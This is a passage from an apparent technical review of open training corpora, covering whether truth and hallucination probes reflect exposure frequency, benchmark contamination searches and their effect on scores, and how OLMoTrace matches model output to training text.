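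A probe can pass these tests by picking up on wording if the true statements are phrased differently from the false ones. To check for this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a second classifier that has access to the words of each statement but not to the model. On most of the truth datasets the paper examined, this classifier did little better than chance. In one test, the training statements were about cities and the test statements were about Spanish words. The wording classifier scored 50%, while truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published for two Llama 2 models scored 96% and 99%.

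Wording therefore can't explain those results, but training exposure might. A classifier given only the test statements gets no information from the millions of web pages where "Paris" and "France" appear together. The language model was trained on such pages, so its activations may reflect how often the pair appeared in them.

The same problem affects probes for other properties. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its count in OLMo 2's corpus. A probe could therefore predict area fairly well by detecting which countries are mentioned most.

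### Truth or familiarity?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's wrong answers into two kinds. If a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably drawing on a real association, since Obama lived and worked there for years. If it says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably just produced a plausible city.

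To tell the two kinds of error apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated wrong ones and 7,381 unassociated wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC of four signals for separating right answers from each kind of error.

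| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. This suggests much of the probes' success on these errors comes from recognizing obscure subjects. Part of the contrast with associated errors also follows from how the errors were sorted, because an answer that hardly depends on the subject is likely to involve different activations from one that depends on it.

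The probes were weak on associated errors but still did better than page views, which did no better than chance. The remaining signal could be truth or a finer kind of familiarity, such as how often the subject and the answer appear together, which page views don't measure.

Probes can measure a model's familiarity with a name before the model answers. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes to distinguish the names of real Polish people and places from invented names of similar length in tokens. The probes worked in all four model families tested. In the two families adapted to Polish, probe scores also correlated with the real names' page views, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other two, the correlation was at most 0.11.

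Two of the Polish models were made by training existing models further on Polish text. This training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other, which is good evidence that exposure to text creates the signal. The signal also affects behavior. Gemma 4 12B sometimes declines to answer, and Brzezinka changed how often it did so by adding or subtracting a "familiarity direction" in its activations. Pushing the activations one way raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing them the other way cut refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero.

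### Recall as a linear map

Merullo and colleagues, who wrote the batch search tool, had actual corpus counts to compare with activations. They studied how a model gets from a subject to an object, for example from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". Dozens of layers of calculation lie between the two, but for some relations a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b

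Here s is the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, c is the rest of the prompt, and F(s, c) is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". W is a grid of numbers that records how much each part of the final activation changes when each part of s changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged W over eight examples of a relation. They calculated b by averaging F(s, c) minus W times s over the same examples. They then multiplied W by a constant chosen for each relation, because the averaged W tends to be too small.

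If the relation is linear, the same W and b should work for other musicians. The main test of this is a score called causality. The researchers use the formula to calculate an edit to the activation for Miles Davis that should make the model predict another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. Causality is the share of these edits that work. A second score, faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same word. Faithfulness can be misleadingly high at early checkpoints, when a model often predicts the same word for everything.

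Across 24 relations at eight checkpoints of OLMo, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together. The correlation was lower with counts of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59).

Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred in the pretraining data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had high causality then, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this, and the GPT-J figure uses whole-document counts.

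The thresholds apply to averages over a relation and don't show how many mentions a model needs to learn one fact. Given five examples, OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was 44%. A model can know facts that this formula doesn't capture, so a low causality score is poor evidence that the model doesn't know them.

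The study did not experimentally vary the counts, so common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency.

### Estimating counts from activations

If frequent relations have better linear maps, the quality of a map should indicate how frequent its terms are. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer, while the other also used causality, faithfulness and two related measures of map quality. They trained each version on 23 relations and tested it on the one left out.

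With the extra measures, about 70% of the estimates of how often an object appeared in OLMo's corpus were within a factor of ten of the true count. The measures reduced the average error from 4.2 to 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, or from a factor of about 67 to about 8. The error for co-occurrence counts fell much less, from a factor of about 10 to about 7, and those estimates were not clearly better than always guessing the average.

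They then trained the method on one model and tested it on another with a different corpus, adjusting for the amount of training text. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten.

| Count being estimated | Trained on | Tested on | With linear-map measures | Without them | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
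| Subject and object together | OLMo | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method transferred well from OLMo to GPT-J for object counts, but the other results are less convincing. Individual estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the method estimated 5,826 when the model was prompted for Prince William's mother and 131 when it was prompted for Prince Harry's. It estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, but the true count is 2,817.

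These errors matter when estimating counts for a model with undisclosed data, but the rough success matters more for interpreting probes. Activations contain information about exposure that the model's probabilities don't, so a probe trained to detect something else may use that information.

### Asking the model

Mozafari and colleagues directly asked models how popular things are and compared the answers with corpus counts. They sampled 5,000 items of each of five types (people, places, organizations, artworks and products) and kept the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned of each type, 2,000 in all. They asked Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B to rate each item's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In a second test, they had the models choose the more popular of two items and used a statistical method to turn these choices into a ranking.

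The table gives the average rank correlation with exposure counts over the five types.

| Source of the ranking | All entities | Rare entities | Common entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ratings | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B, ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

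The correlations across all entities look strong partly because the sample leaves out entities with mid-range exposure. If a model could tell the rare group from the common one but ranked the entities within each group at random, its overall correlation would still be 0.75. The correlations within each group are better evidence that the models' judgments follow exposure more finely than a split between rare and common.

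The low correlations for rare entities have a similar problem. Rare entities are the bottom 4% of each sample, so their counts cover only a narrow range, and a missed alias or a slightly inconsistent judgment can change their order. A correlation of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that the models are less sensitive to frequency among rare names than among common ones.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments match exposure more closely than they match Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't test this directly, because they compare the models' rankings and the page-view rankings with exposure but not with each other. The correlations do show that, among rare entities, the models' choices follow exposure more closely than page views do.

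Researchers can also ask a model whether its own answers are right. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 2 on multiple-choice questions, some drawn from text in its training corpus and others about events after March 2025, when the model was already out. The 32-billion-parameter model was right about whether its answers were correct 84% of the time on questions from academic papers in the corpus, but only 53% to 55% of the time on questions about the later events.

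Ye and colleagues describe this as a collapse of self-assessment on unseen content. But the model had answered 83% of the academic questions correctly, so approving every answer would have scored about as well. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 76% of the academic questions correctly but judged only 28% of its answers correctly, roughly what it would score by rejecting nearly all of them. Self-assessment scores are hard to interpret without these baselines.

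### How a truth signal can form

A model has no direct access to the world, so it isn't obvious why its activations should separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the rest of the page better by expecting more falsehoods.

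They tested this with a very small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, like "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of examples both attributes were right, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects whether the first attribute is right can therefore set its confidence in the second more accurately.

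The model memorized the right attributes within about 1,000 batches. At first it predicted the right attribute even after a false statement. A linear classifier could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the usual attribute after a false statement.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens. The model learns vectors for a subject and its usual attribute that partly cancel when added, so a usual pair leaves a shorter vector than an unusual one. The model then rescales all vectors to a standard length. This magnifies the rest of the activation after a usual pair, which makes the next prediction more confident and puts true and false examples on opposite sides of a line.

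Larger transformers trained on simple English statements went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, the right ending to a sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Pushing the activations in the "true" direction partly reversed this drop.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. It comes from news articles in which events labeled "certain-false" appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a company did not go bankrupt would count as "certain-false".

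In the small model, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows a subject in the training data. If 99% of examples gave the wrong capital of France, the model would learn a direction that marks the wrong capital as true. The experiment shows how a truth signal can arise from exposure, but it can't show that a model distinguishes truth from what its corpus most often states.

### Where hallucination labels come from

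Hallucination probes need examples labeled as hallucinated or not. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each one and labeled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinations.

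A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia. The labeling process caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The probe scores every token as the model writes, and the highest score within a name or date becomes that item's score. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a method that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The probe caught 65% of the hallucinated items at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

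The labels depend on what a web search can find, which probably favors well-known names. A real but obscure court case may get the label "insufficient information" and so count as a hallucination. The probe could then learn to flag obscurity. Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's text almost as well as in the first model's text. They interpret this as evidence of a general signal of factuality, but it would also happen if the same names were unfamiliar to both models.

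The same probe reached 0.86 on mathematics problems, which is harder to explain by familiarity with names because those problems usually contain none. But Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't target false relations between real things, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues found those errors the hardest to detect.

### Matching true and false statements on exposure

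With an open corpus, a researcher can choose statements for which truth and familiarity point in different directions.

| Statement | True? | Do the names often appear together? | Truth probe | Familiarity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | No | Yes | Low | High |
| The Tarn Skerry lighthouse opened in 1884 | Yes | No | High | Low |
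| The Tarn Skerry lighthouse opened in 1879 | No | No | Low | Low |

Most ordinary test sets consist mainly of statements like the first and last, on which the two probes agree. A matched test would compare the first statement with the second, and the third with the fourth. The statements in each pair share a subject, and the researcher would choose a false answer that appears about as often as the true one, both in the whole corpus and alongside the subject.

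The researcher would then retest the probe on the matched pairs. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe's earlier success came from exposure. Training a classifier on the counts alone would also show how much of the probe's original score they can reproduce.

The researcher should match how often the names in each claim appear together, but not how many pages state the claim. If the corpus stated that Obama was born in Chicago as often as it stated that he was born in Honolulu, a model would have little basis for preferring the truth.

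The next test compares supported and unsupported questions that the model gets wrong. For each question, the researcher uses the probe to score both the right answer and the model's wrong answer, and records how often the right one scores higher. If this happens much more often for the supported questions, the model probably retained something from the text that it failed to express.

No published study appears to have run this full control. Ye and colleagues come closest. They compared questions about frequently mentioned entities with questions about entities that appear exactly once in the corpus, and trained their probes on one right and one wrong answer per question. Both answers therefore concern the same subject, but they did not match the answers on frequency.

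The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of the questions about once-only entities correctly, while a linear probe scored 84%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stores rare facts it can't express. However, the probe's score is the average probability it gave to right answers, so a probe that gave every answer a probability of 84%, right or wrong, would score the same.

A second classifier is easier to compare with the model because it had to choose one of the four options. It answered 76% of the questions about once-only entities correctly, which suggests a gap between what the model stores and what it answers. But on one set of questions about events after the model's release, the same method was right 49% to 60% of the time, depending on model size, compared with 25% for guessing. The models can't have learned those answers in training, so the classifier must have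 used something else, such as clues in the wording or general knowledge that made one option more plausible. On another set of later questions, it was right only 28% to 41% of the time.

Fiction can also help separate familiarity from truth, because a statement from a famous novel can be familiar to a model without being true of the real world. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such statements with unfamiliar invented ones. The models' training data were unavailable, so the familiarity of each statement had to be assumed from its source. With an open corpus, researchers could count how often each statement appears in the training data.

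A researcher can also control exposure directly by training on invented facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) created 50 pairs of fictional people and continued training existing models on sentences about them. It varied how often each person appeared with a particular institution but kept the number of sentences per person the same. This changed which person the models later preferred as the answer to the same question. Adding a truth probe to an experiment like this would show whether the probe's score follows the facts or the number of repetitions.

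The tagged Wikipedia corpus that Gottesman and colleagues built is a practical starting point for studying real facts, because researchers could use it to match statements on exposure at every checkpoint. But their largest model has only 1 billion parameters, and a larger one might represent truth differently.

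## Finding test questions in the training data

Developers usually describe a model's abilities by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. These questions represent a much larger set that nobody could test in full. If some of the benchmark questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may do better on the benchmark than it would on the larger set. With an open corpus, an auditor can search the training data for the questions.

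Suppose a model can answer half the questions of a certain kind, but 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leaked into its training data and it answers 90% of those correctly. It gets 270 of the leaked questions and 350 of the other 700 right, so it scores 62% instead of 50%. The error depends on how many questions leaked and how much the leak raised the model's accuracy on them.

It is hard to predict how much leaked test questions will raise a model's score. Wei and colleagues raised Hubble's accuracy on some test questions by inserting a single copy of them into its training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) used MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions. The researchers trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set. Scores improved sharply only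 at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

### From exact matches to equivalent problems

The strictest search looks for an exact copy of a whole test item, so it misses copies with trivial differences. For example, an MMLU question about extending customers' credit from 30 to 60 days appears on a web page with its options labeled A to D, while the benchmark numbers them 0 to 3. Xu and colleagues, who built infini-gram mini, found the page by searching for 50-character pieces of the question.

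An n-gram search allows more variation. It typically ignores capitalization and punctuation, then checks whether a document shares runs of 10 to 20 tokens with the test item. If a quiz page printed the credit question in capital letters, a case-sensitive substring search would miss it, but an n-gram search would find it.

Neither method finds a test question that has been translated. An embedding model can, because it turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used this method to search Olmo 3's pretraining data for MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python tasks. One task is to write a function that sorts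 a dictionary by value. The search found the same instruction in Chinese, above a line of code that carries it out.

Translated test questions may become more common in training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus of text translated into 36 languages, warns that such questions can raise scores while evading simple overlap filters. The released corpus was not decontaminated.

The loosest method uses a language model to judge whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other. Another MBPP task is to find the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s where the 0s most outnumber the 1s. Olmo 3's post-training data includes a task to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first task becomes the second, and the same short algorithm solves both. The two tasks are worded so differently that a similarity cutoff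 strict enough to exclude merely related problems would probably miss the pair.

No similarity cutoff cleanly separates equivalent pairs from the rest. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were equivalent, and even above 0.8 only 60% to 85% were. There were far too many possible pairs to run a language model on all of them, so the team used embeddings to choose candidates and a language model to judge them.

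### Twenty-four benchmarks in three corpora

Xu and colleagues applied the substring test to 24 benchmarks, taking up to 1,000 items from each test set. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character pieces, each starting one word after the previous one, and calculated the share of pieces that appear in a corpus. They call an item clean if the share is under 20%, suspicious if it is between 20% and 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. For most benchmarks they searched for the question, but for reading tests they searched for the passage.

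The table gives the percentage of dirty items for the benchmarks with the highest rates, along with two mathematics tests.

| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
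| CoQA | Reading | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 |
| OpenbookQA | School science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

SQuAD has the highest rate, but the rates for ARC and MMLU are more serious because they count matches to the test questions themselves. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may be an old copy of an article without any of the test questions.

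Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare each dirty item with the matching text. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the matches included the correct answer in the same form as the benchmark, and 11% included the question without an answer. About 1% were accidental, such as a language-lesson dialogue containing the line "Where do you buy vegetables?", which is also a question in a commonsense test.

A benchmark with a dirty rate of zero may still be contaminated. HellaSwag, another commonsense test, has no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of the 1,000 items checked are suspicious. The method also can't find reworded questions. It marks only 0.4% of MBPP as dirty in DCLM-baseline, but a search for equivalent tasks gives a very different figure.

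Rates can change abruptly from one web crawl to the next. Xu and colleagues post results for newer crawls in their *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. GSM8K's rate was 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The rate most likely jumped because the middle crawl included a few pages containing most of the test set. In that crawl, 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems were also dirty. A developer may filter out pages with test questions before training on these crawls.

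### Cleaning Olmo 3's midtraining data

Developers can remove leaked questions before training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon that works in two phases. The first samples runs of tokens at regular intervals in each document and looks them up in a list of runs from the benchmarks. If one matches, the second phase counts how many neighboring runs in both directions also match. If the resulting score is over a threshold, the program removes the document. Sampling keeps the search fast, since most documents never reach the second phase.

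Olmo 3's developers used decon on the data for midtraining and long-context extension because earlier research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The Hubble models support this choice, since they forgot texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* also supports it, finding that models could forget even test questions repeated 144 times if they trained on more than five times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, well above that threshold of about 100. The choice is riskier for questions that appear late in pretraining, because the model has less training left in which to forget them.

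The filter took several attempts to get right. The first version failed on SQuAD because of a preprocessing error, and it also failed on DROP, a reading test that asks short questions about long passages. Ettinger and colleagues then matched questions, answers and passages separately. For multiple-choice tests, they matched the full text of the answer instead of its letter.

Much of the contamination came from datasets the team had reused, particularly Flan and Nemotron. Flan's creators built it by putting benchmark questions into templates, and the search found entire validation and test splits. Decon also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples, because the team evaluates on some benchmarks' training questions to get larger samples.

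To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice, once with the cleaned data and once with the original. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and a set of mathematics problems were substantially higher with the original data. Some of this gain may be legitimate, because removing DROP's training examples also removes ordinary practice in that kind of question. On a set of programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after cleaning. Marin's developers saw the same thing with their own open model and suggest that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. Finding a question in the corpus therefore doesn't show that it raised the score.

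Other developers now use decon too. *FLUX* (2026) reports that decon flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%. The rate per document is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark leaked, because one page can contain a whole test. The 117 documents that matched MMLU accounted for 322 contaminated test instances. An auditor should report the share of test questions that leaked, as Xu and colleagues do.

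### Searching for equivalent problems

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicates that overlap filters miss. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. A harder problem that includes the test problem also counts. They call training on such items soft contamination.

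The search covered a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all the post-training data for its Instruct model, but excluded long-context data. For each test item, it took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of the five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of test item and candidate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash accepted.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The table shows how the duplicates relate to the test items, based on all confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of the MBPP pairs.

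| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The opposite problem, solved the same way | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

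Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some real duplicates. In a check against 190 hand-labeled pairs, that judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general.

False matches have the opposite effect and inflate the share of tasks counted as duplicated. The judge accepted unrelated MBPP pairs 4.5% of the time. If such errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99% of the time. The second judge should remove many of these, but the published checks don't show how many. The closest match alone was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP tasks, which is better evidence that nearly all MBPP tasks have a duplicate. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for 28% of tasks.

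Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. The researchers reproduced several developers' published methods and applied them to the confirmed pairs. The best, a 50-character substring match like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's own method removed 5.8% and 0.1%. Combined, the methods removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates are probably lower than they would be on raw data, since Ettinger and colleagues had already removed many of the easy matches.

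Contamination of this kind may be more common in newer corpora, because developers increasingly make training data by rewording existing documents, which creates many semantic duplicates. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively little of this reworded text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six fully open models, and about 10 trillion tokens of the released pretraining data are synthetic, so this data could be used to test whether such contamination is more common.

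### What duplicates do to scores

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues made their own for three benchmarks. They rewrote MBPP's tasks and solutions and reworded ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. For MuSR, whose murder mysteries each come from a diagram of clues, they generated new stories from the same or slightly altered diagrams.

Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of half the items in each benchmark, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. If scores rise on the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data but not on the related benchmark, they call the result shallow generalization.

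The table gives percent accuracy on the duplicated half before the slash and on the other half after it. It uses the most heavily altered MuSR stories and the ZebraLogic puzzles that were only reworded.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates | Related benchmark, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.8 |
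| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

MuSR fits the pattern best, but its related benchmark, TrueDetective, is a poor control. Guessing would score about 24% on it, so it may be too hard for this model to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control, because its science questions have little to do with logic puzzles. The only good control is HumanEval, which tests short Python functions, as MBPP does. The HumanEval score rose by 12 points, which shows that the skill did transfer.

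Another control was to train on the non-duplicate texts that the embedding model ranked closest to the test items. This barely changed the MuSR score, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that similar subject matter isn't enough to change it. But no text in the searched data resembled a MuSR mystery. The highest similarity was about 0.4, so this control tested training on largely unrelated text.

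A better control would be to train on new mysteries that don't copy any test item. The equal gains on the two halves of MuSR suggest that new mysteries would help as much as the duplicates, because a duplicate of some other item is only another mystery of the same type for a test item in the second half.

The next experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. Among the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP task, about 40% of the sampled matches were real duplicates of that task, or about 4 per task in every 10,000 training examples. To apply this rate to MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. They then fine-tuned three base models for ten passes and tested them on the other 125 mysteries.

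| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies | Gain from semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 11.4 points |

The estimate has come down since an earlier summary of the project, on co-author Gavin Leech's page *soft contamination*, which reported a gain of 13 to 19 points on held-out items at realistic contamination rates. The gain for Olmo 3 also depends on when training stops. After five passes, the models trained with and without semantic duplicates scored about the same. With further training, the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap.

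The rate is also less realistic than it sounds. It comes from beginner programming tasks, which are probably among the most duplicated problems anywhere, while MuSR had no duplicates in the data searched. Including duplicates of all 125 mysteries at once also made one training example in 20 a murder mystery. The experiment shows that modest practice on a type of puzzle can raise scores on new puzzles of that type by about ten points, but not that published MuSR scores are ten points too high.

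### Practice or contamination?

One objection is that people learn by solving similar problems. A student who has practiced finding the largest sum in a list and then recognizes that the same method works for a question about 0s and 1s has learned something useful. Any large collection of code will also include a function for the volume of a sphere, which is one of MBPP's tasks. Removing everything equivalent to a test question would remove much of what the test is about.

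Spiesberger and colleagues accept that some developers aim to cover every common task in training, and that a model built this way may be useful even if it generalizes poorly. But they argue that its scores then no longer come from a test that is separate from the training data, and that developers should say so. They add that a model that fills in gaps between familiar examples may still fail on new kinds of problems.

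The objection is strong when a score is used to describe performance in ordinary use. People ask for short Python functions like those in MBPP, so a model that learned from equivalent tasks will do well for them. The objection is weaker when someone cites a score as evidence that a model can reason through unfamiliar problems. A model that has practiced hundreds of MuSR-style mysteries may have learned how clues are hidden in those stories, which would help little in a real investigation.

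Word-for-word leaks are easier to judge. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* attributes the gains from copies of MATH to superficial memorization. In the fine-tuning experiments, exact copies of MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 17 points on those tasks and only 2 points on the rest. Reworded versions raised accuracy less on the copied tasks and more on the others, as expected if the model was learning a skill.

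Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting, next to each main benchmark, a related one on which the model scores well above chance. With an open corpus, an auditor can also report separate scores for questions with an exact copy in the training data, those with only a semantic duplicate and those with neither. The three groups may differ in difficulty (the easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have duplicates), so the auditor should compare questions of similar difficulty.

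### How outsiders found the ZebraLogic puzzles

While looking for reworded puzzles, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies. The data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set and at least 70% of its puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. The Olmo team had published the model's ZebraLogic score, and has since fixed the error.

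The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last rise probably came from training on the test puzzles. That is plausible, but the score had already risen by ten points in the second stage, whose data contained no copies of the puzzles. Retraining without the leaked puzzles would show whether they caused the last rise.

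Nothing in the published scores pointed to a leak, because a 4.5-point gain from a third stage looks like normal progress. Asking the model to recite the puzzles might not have exposed the leak either, because reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to reproduce the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the puzzles in the training data because Ai2 had released the dataset. With a closed model, outsiders can test for signs of contamination but can't search the training data.

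They warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models, since nobody can run the same search on most of its competitors. Criticizing Olmo for the test questions found in its training data would also give developers a reason to keep their data private.

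## Tracing an output to the documents behind it

A search can find a leaked test question in the training data, but measuring how much the leak changed the model's score requires retraining. The same problem arises with any answer a model gives. Someone who asks where an answer came from may mean any of three questions.

| Question | For the answer "1884" | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents share the output's words? | Any page with the phrase "entered service in 1884" | Exact matching, as in OLMoTrace |
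| Which documents state the fact? | The local-history page that dates the lighthouse, whatever its wording | Text search, followed by reading |
| Which documents changed the model so that it gave this output? | Pages whose removal from training would make "1884" less likely | Influence estimates, or retraining |

The documents that share an output's words, state the same fact, and influenced the model can all be different. A page about a ferry that entered service in 1884 shares the words but is unrelated to the Tarn Skerry lighthouse. A local-history page states the fact but may have had no lasting effect on the model. Pages about other lighthouses may have made the model more likely to give a date in the 1880s without mentioning Tarn Skerry.

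### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a model's response that appear word for word in its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, midtraining and post-training data. It works in five steps.

1. **Find the longest matches.** For each token in the response, the program finds the longest run of tokens that starts there and occurs in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop partway through a word. The program discards any run that lies inside a longer one.
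2. **Keep the most unusual runs.** The program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run. It keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping runs into one highlight and combines excerpts from the same document.
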